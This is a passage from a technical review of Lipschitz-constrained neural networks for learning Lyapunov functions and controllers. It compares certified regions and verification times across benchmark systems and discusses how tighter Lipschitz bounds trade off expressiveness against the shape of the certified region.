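| System | States | Lipschitz networks | LQR | Neural Lyapunov control | Verification time |
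|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 72% | 23% | 29% | 0.7 s |
| Path following | 2 | 62% | 51% | 44% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 40% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 1.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 5.4% | 0.2% | no result | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not given | not given | not given | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | not given | not given | not given | 9.5 hours |

The regions are much larger than those of the older methods, but the Lipschitz bounds may not be the cause, because the training loss also rewards large regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* does not test the same training without these bounds.

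A sweep of the bound on V is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speedup comes from a loss of relative precision. Halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 cut the verification time from 506 to 293 seconds for the quadrotor and from 9.5 to 5.1 hours for the arm. But dividing V by two only gives another Lyapunov function with the same sublevel sets. As the researchers point out, scaling V down shrinks the quantity to be verified along with the error, while the solver's tolerance stays fixed.

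### A sweep that changes the shape of V

Ledesma Martin and Pauli vary a bound that rescaling cannot undo. Their Lyapunov function, called a PLNet (Polyak–Łojasiewicz network), is

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network built so that, for all x and y,

μ|x − y| ≤ |G(x) − G(y)| ≤ ν|x − y|

V therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Each sublevel set contains a disc and fits inside another with a radius ν/μ times as large. With μ fixed at 0.5, this ratio is 2 for ν = 1 and 32 for ν = 16, so a small ν rules out long, thin contours.

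| ν | Side of the verified square, pendulum | Certified area, pendulum | Share of the square | Certified area, path tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1,511 | 48% | 27.1 |
| 2 | 46 | 558 | 26% | 19.5 |
| 4 | 52 | 494 | 18% | 12.8 |
| 8 | 54 | 464 | 16% | 17.7 |
| 16 | 44 | 232 | 12% | 18.8 |

All areas are given after expansion without retraining. For the pendulum, the verified square changes little and with no clear trend, but the share of it filled by the sublevel set drops from 48 to 12 per cent. Most of the lost area is therefore due to the contours of V, not to a failure to prove decrease. The bounds on G support this. They guarantee that, on a verified square of side 2d, the certified region contains a disc of radius dμ/ν, and this radius falls from 14 in the first row to 0.69 in the last.

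The bound applies to G, and the controller was an unconstrained ReLU network in every run, so the sweep does not test whether a controller should have a small Lipschitz constant. An engineer can therefore restrict V to rounder contours without limiting how steeply the controller reacts, although V and the controller train together and each run ends with a different controller.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance, since each row is a single run. In the main experiment, five pendulum runs with ν = 2 had a mean area of 821 and a standard deviation of 252. The steps from 558 to 494 and 464 are small compared with that standard deviation, while the drop from 1,511 to 232 is much larger than it. For path tracking, the trend is weaker, and the area rises again after ν = 4.

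### What tight bounds cost

A network with a small Lipschitz constant may be unable to control the plant, and an unstable plant sets a hard lower limit on that constant. For example, the pendulum in the study of robust control Lyapunov functions has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, so at a small angle x₁ from upright, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 9.81x₁. When the pendulum is at rest, a controller with Lipschitz constant L and zero output at the target can oppose this with a torque of at most Lx₁. If L is below 9.81, the pendulum falls further, however the network was trained.

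Bounds from a stability proof, such as Talukder and Kumar's largest admissible bound, set an upper limit on L. If this limit is too small, the linear part K must stabilize the system and the network can only make corrections, as in Gu and Kumar's quadcopter.

Pauli and colleagues write that the fit generally deteriorates as the bound tightens, and above the hard limit this deterioration is gradual. On a classification problem with two inputs, ul Abdeen and colleagues lowered the bound from 339 to 35, and accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.2 per cent. On a similar problem, however, Pauli and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 88.7 to 90.6 per cent, because the unconstrained network had overfitted.

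The robust Lyapunov function paper concedes that its networks are less expressive. To compensate, it gives the controller a generous bound, at or slightly above the norm of the LQR gain. The bound is 38 for the pendulum, almost four times the hard limit, and 84 for the cart with a pole. The resulting controllers settled faster than LQR on four of the five systems with settling times for both. These results are reassuring about generous bounds but don't show how well controllers perform under tight ones.

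There is less evidence that tight bounds make training fail. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that they can, and the other group adds that a very small bound flattens V, which gives gradient descent little signal. But every run in both sweeps succeeded. The pendulum with ν = 1 came closest to failing, since it needed three rounds of training and verification while the other values of ν needed one, but it also had the largest certified region.

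A well-chosen restriction can make training easier. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) argues that plain networks are hard to train under many Lyapunov conditions because the space of possible weights is too broad, and proposes building known structure into the networks. The experiments of Ledesma Martin and Pauli support this. On the pendulum, using a PLNet as V led to successful verification in the first round for all five seeds, while a plain ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

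The best degree of restriction depends on the plant. A quadratic V is a PLNet in which G is linear, so it is far less expressive. After expansion, the quadratic certified a smaller average area than the PLNet on the pendulum (324 against 821) but a larger one on path tracking (56 against 24).
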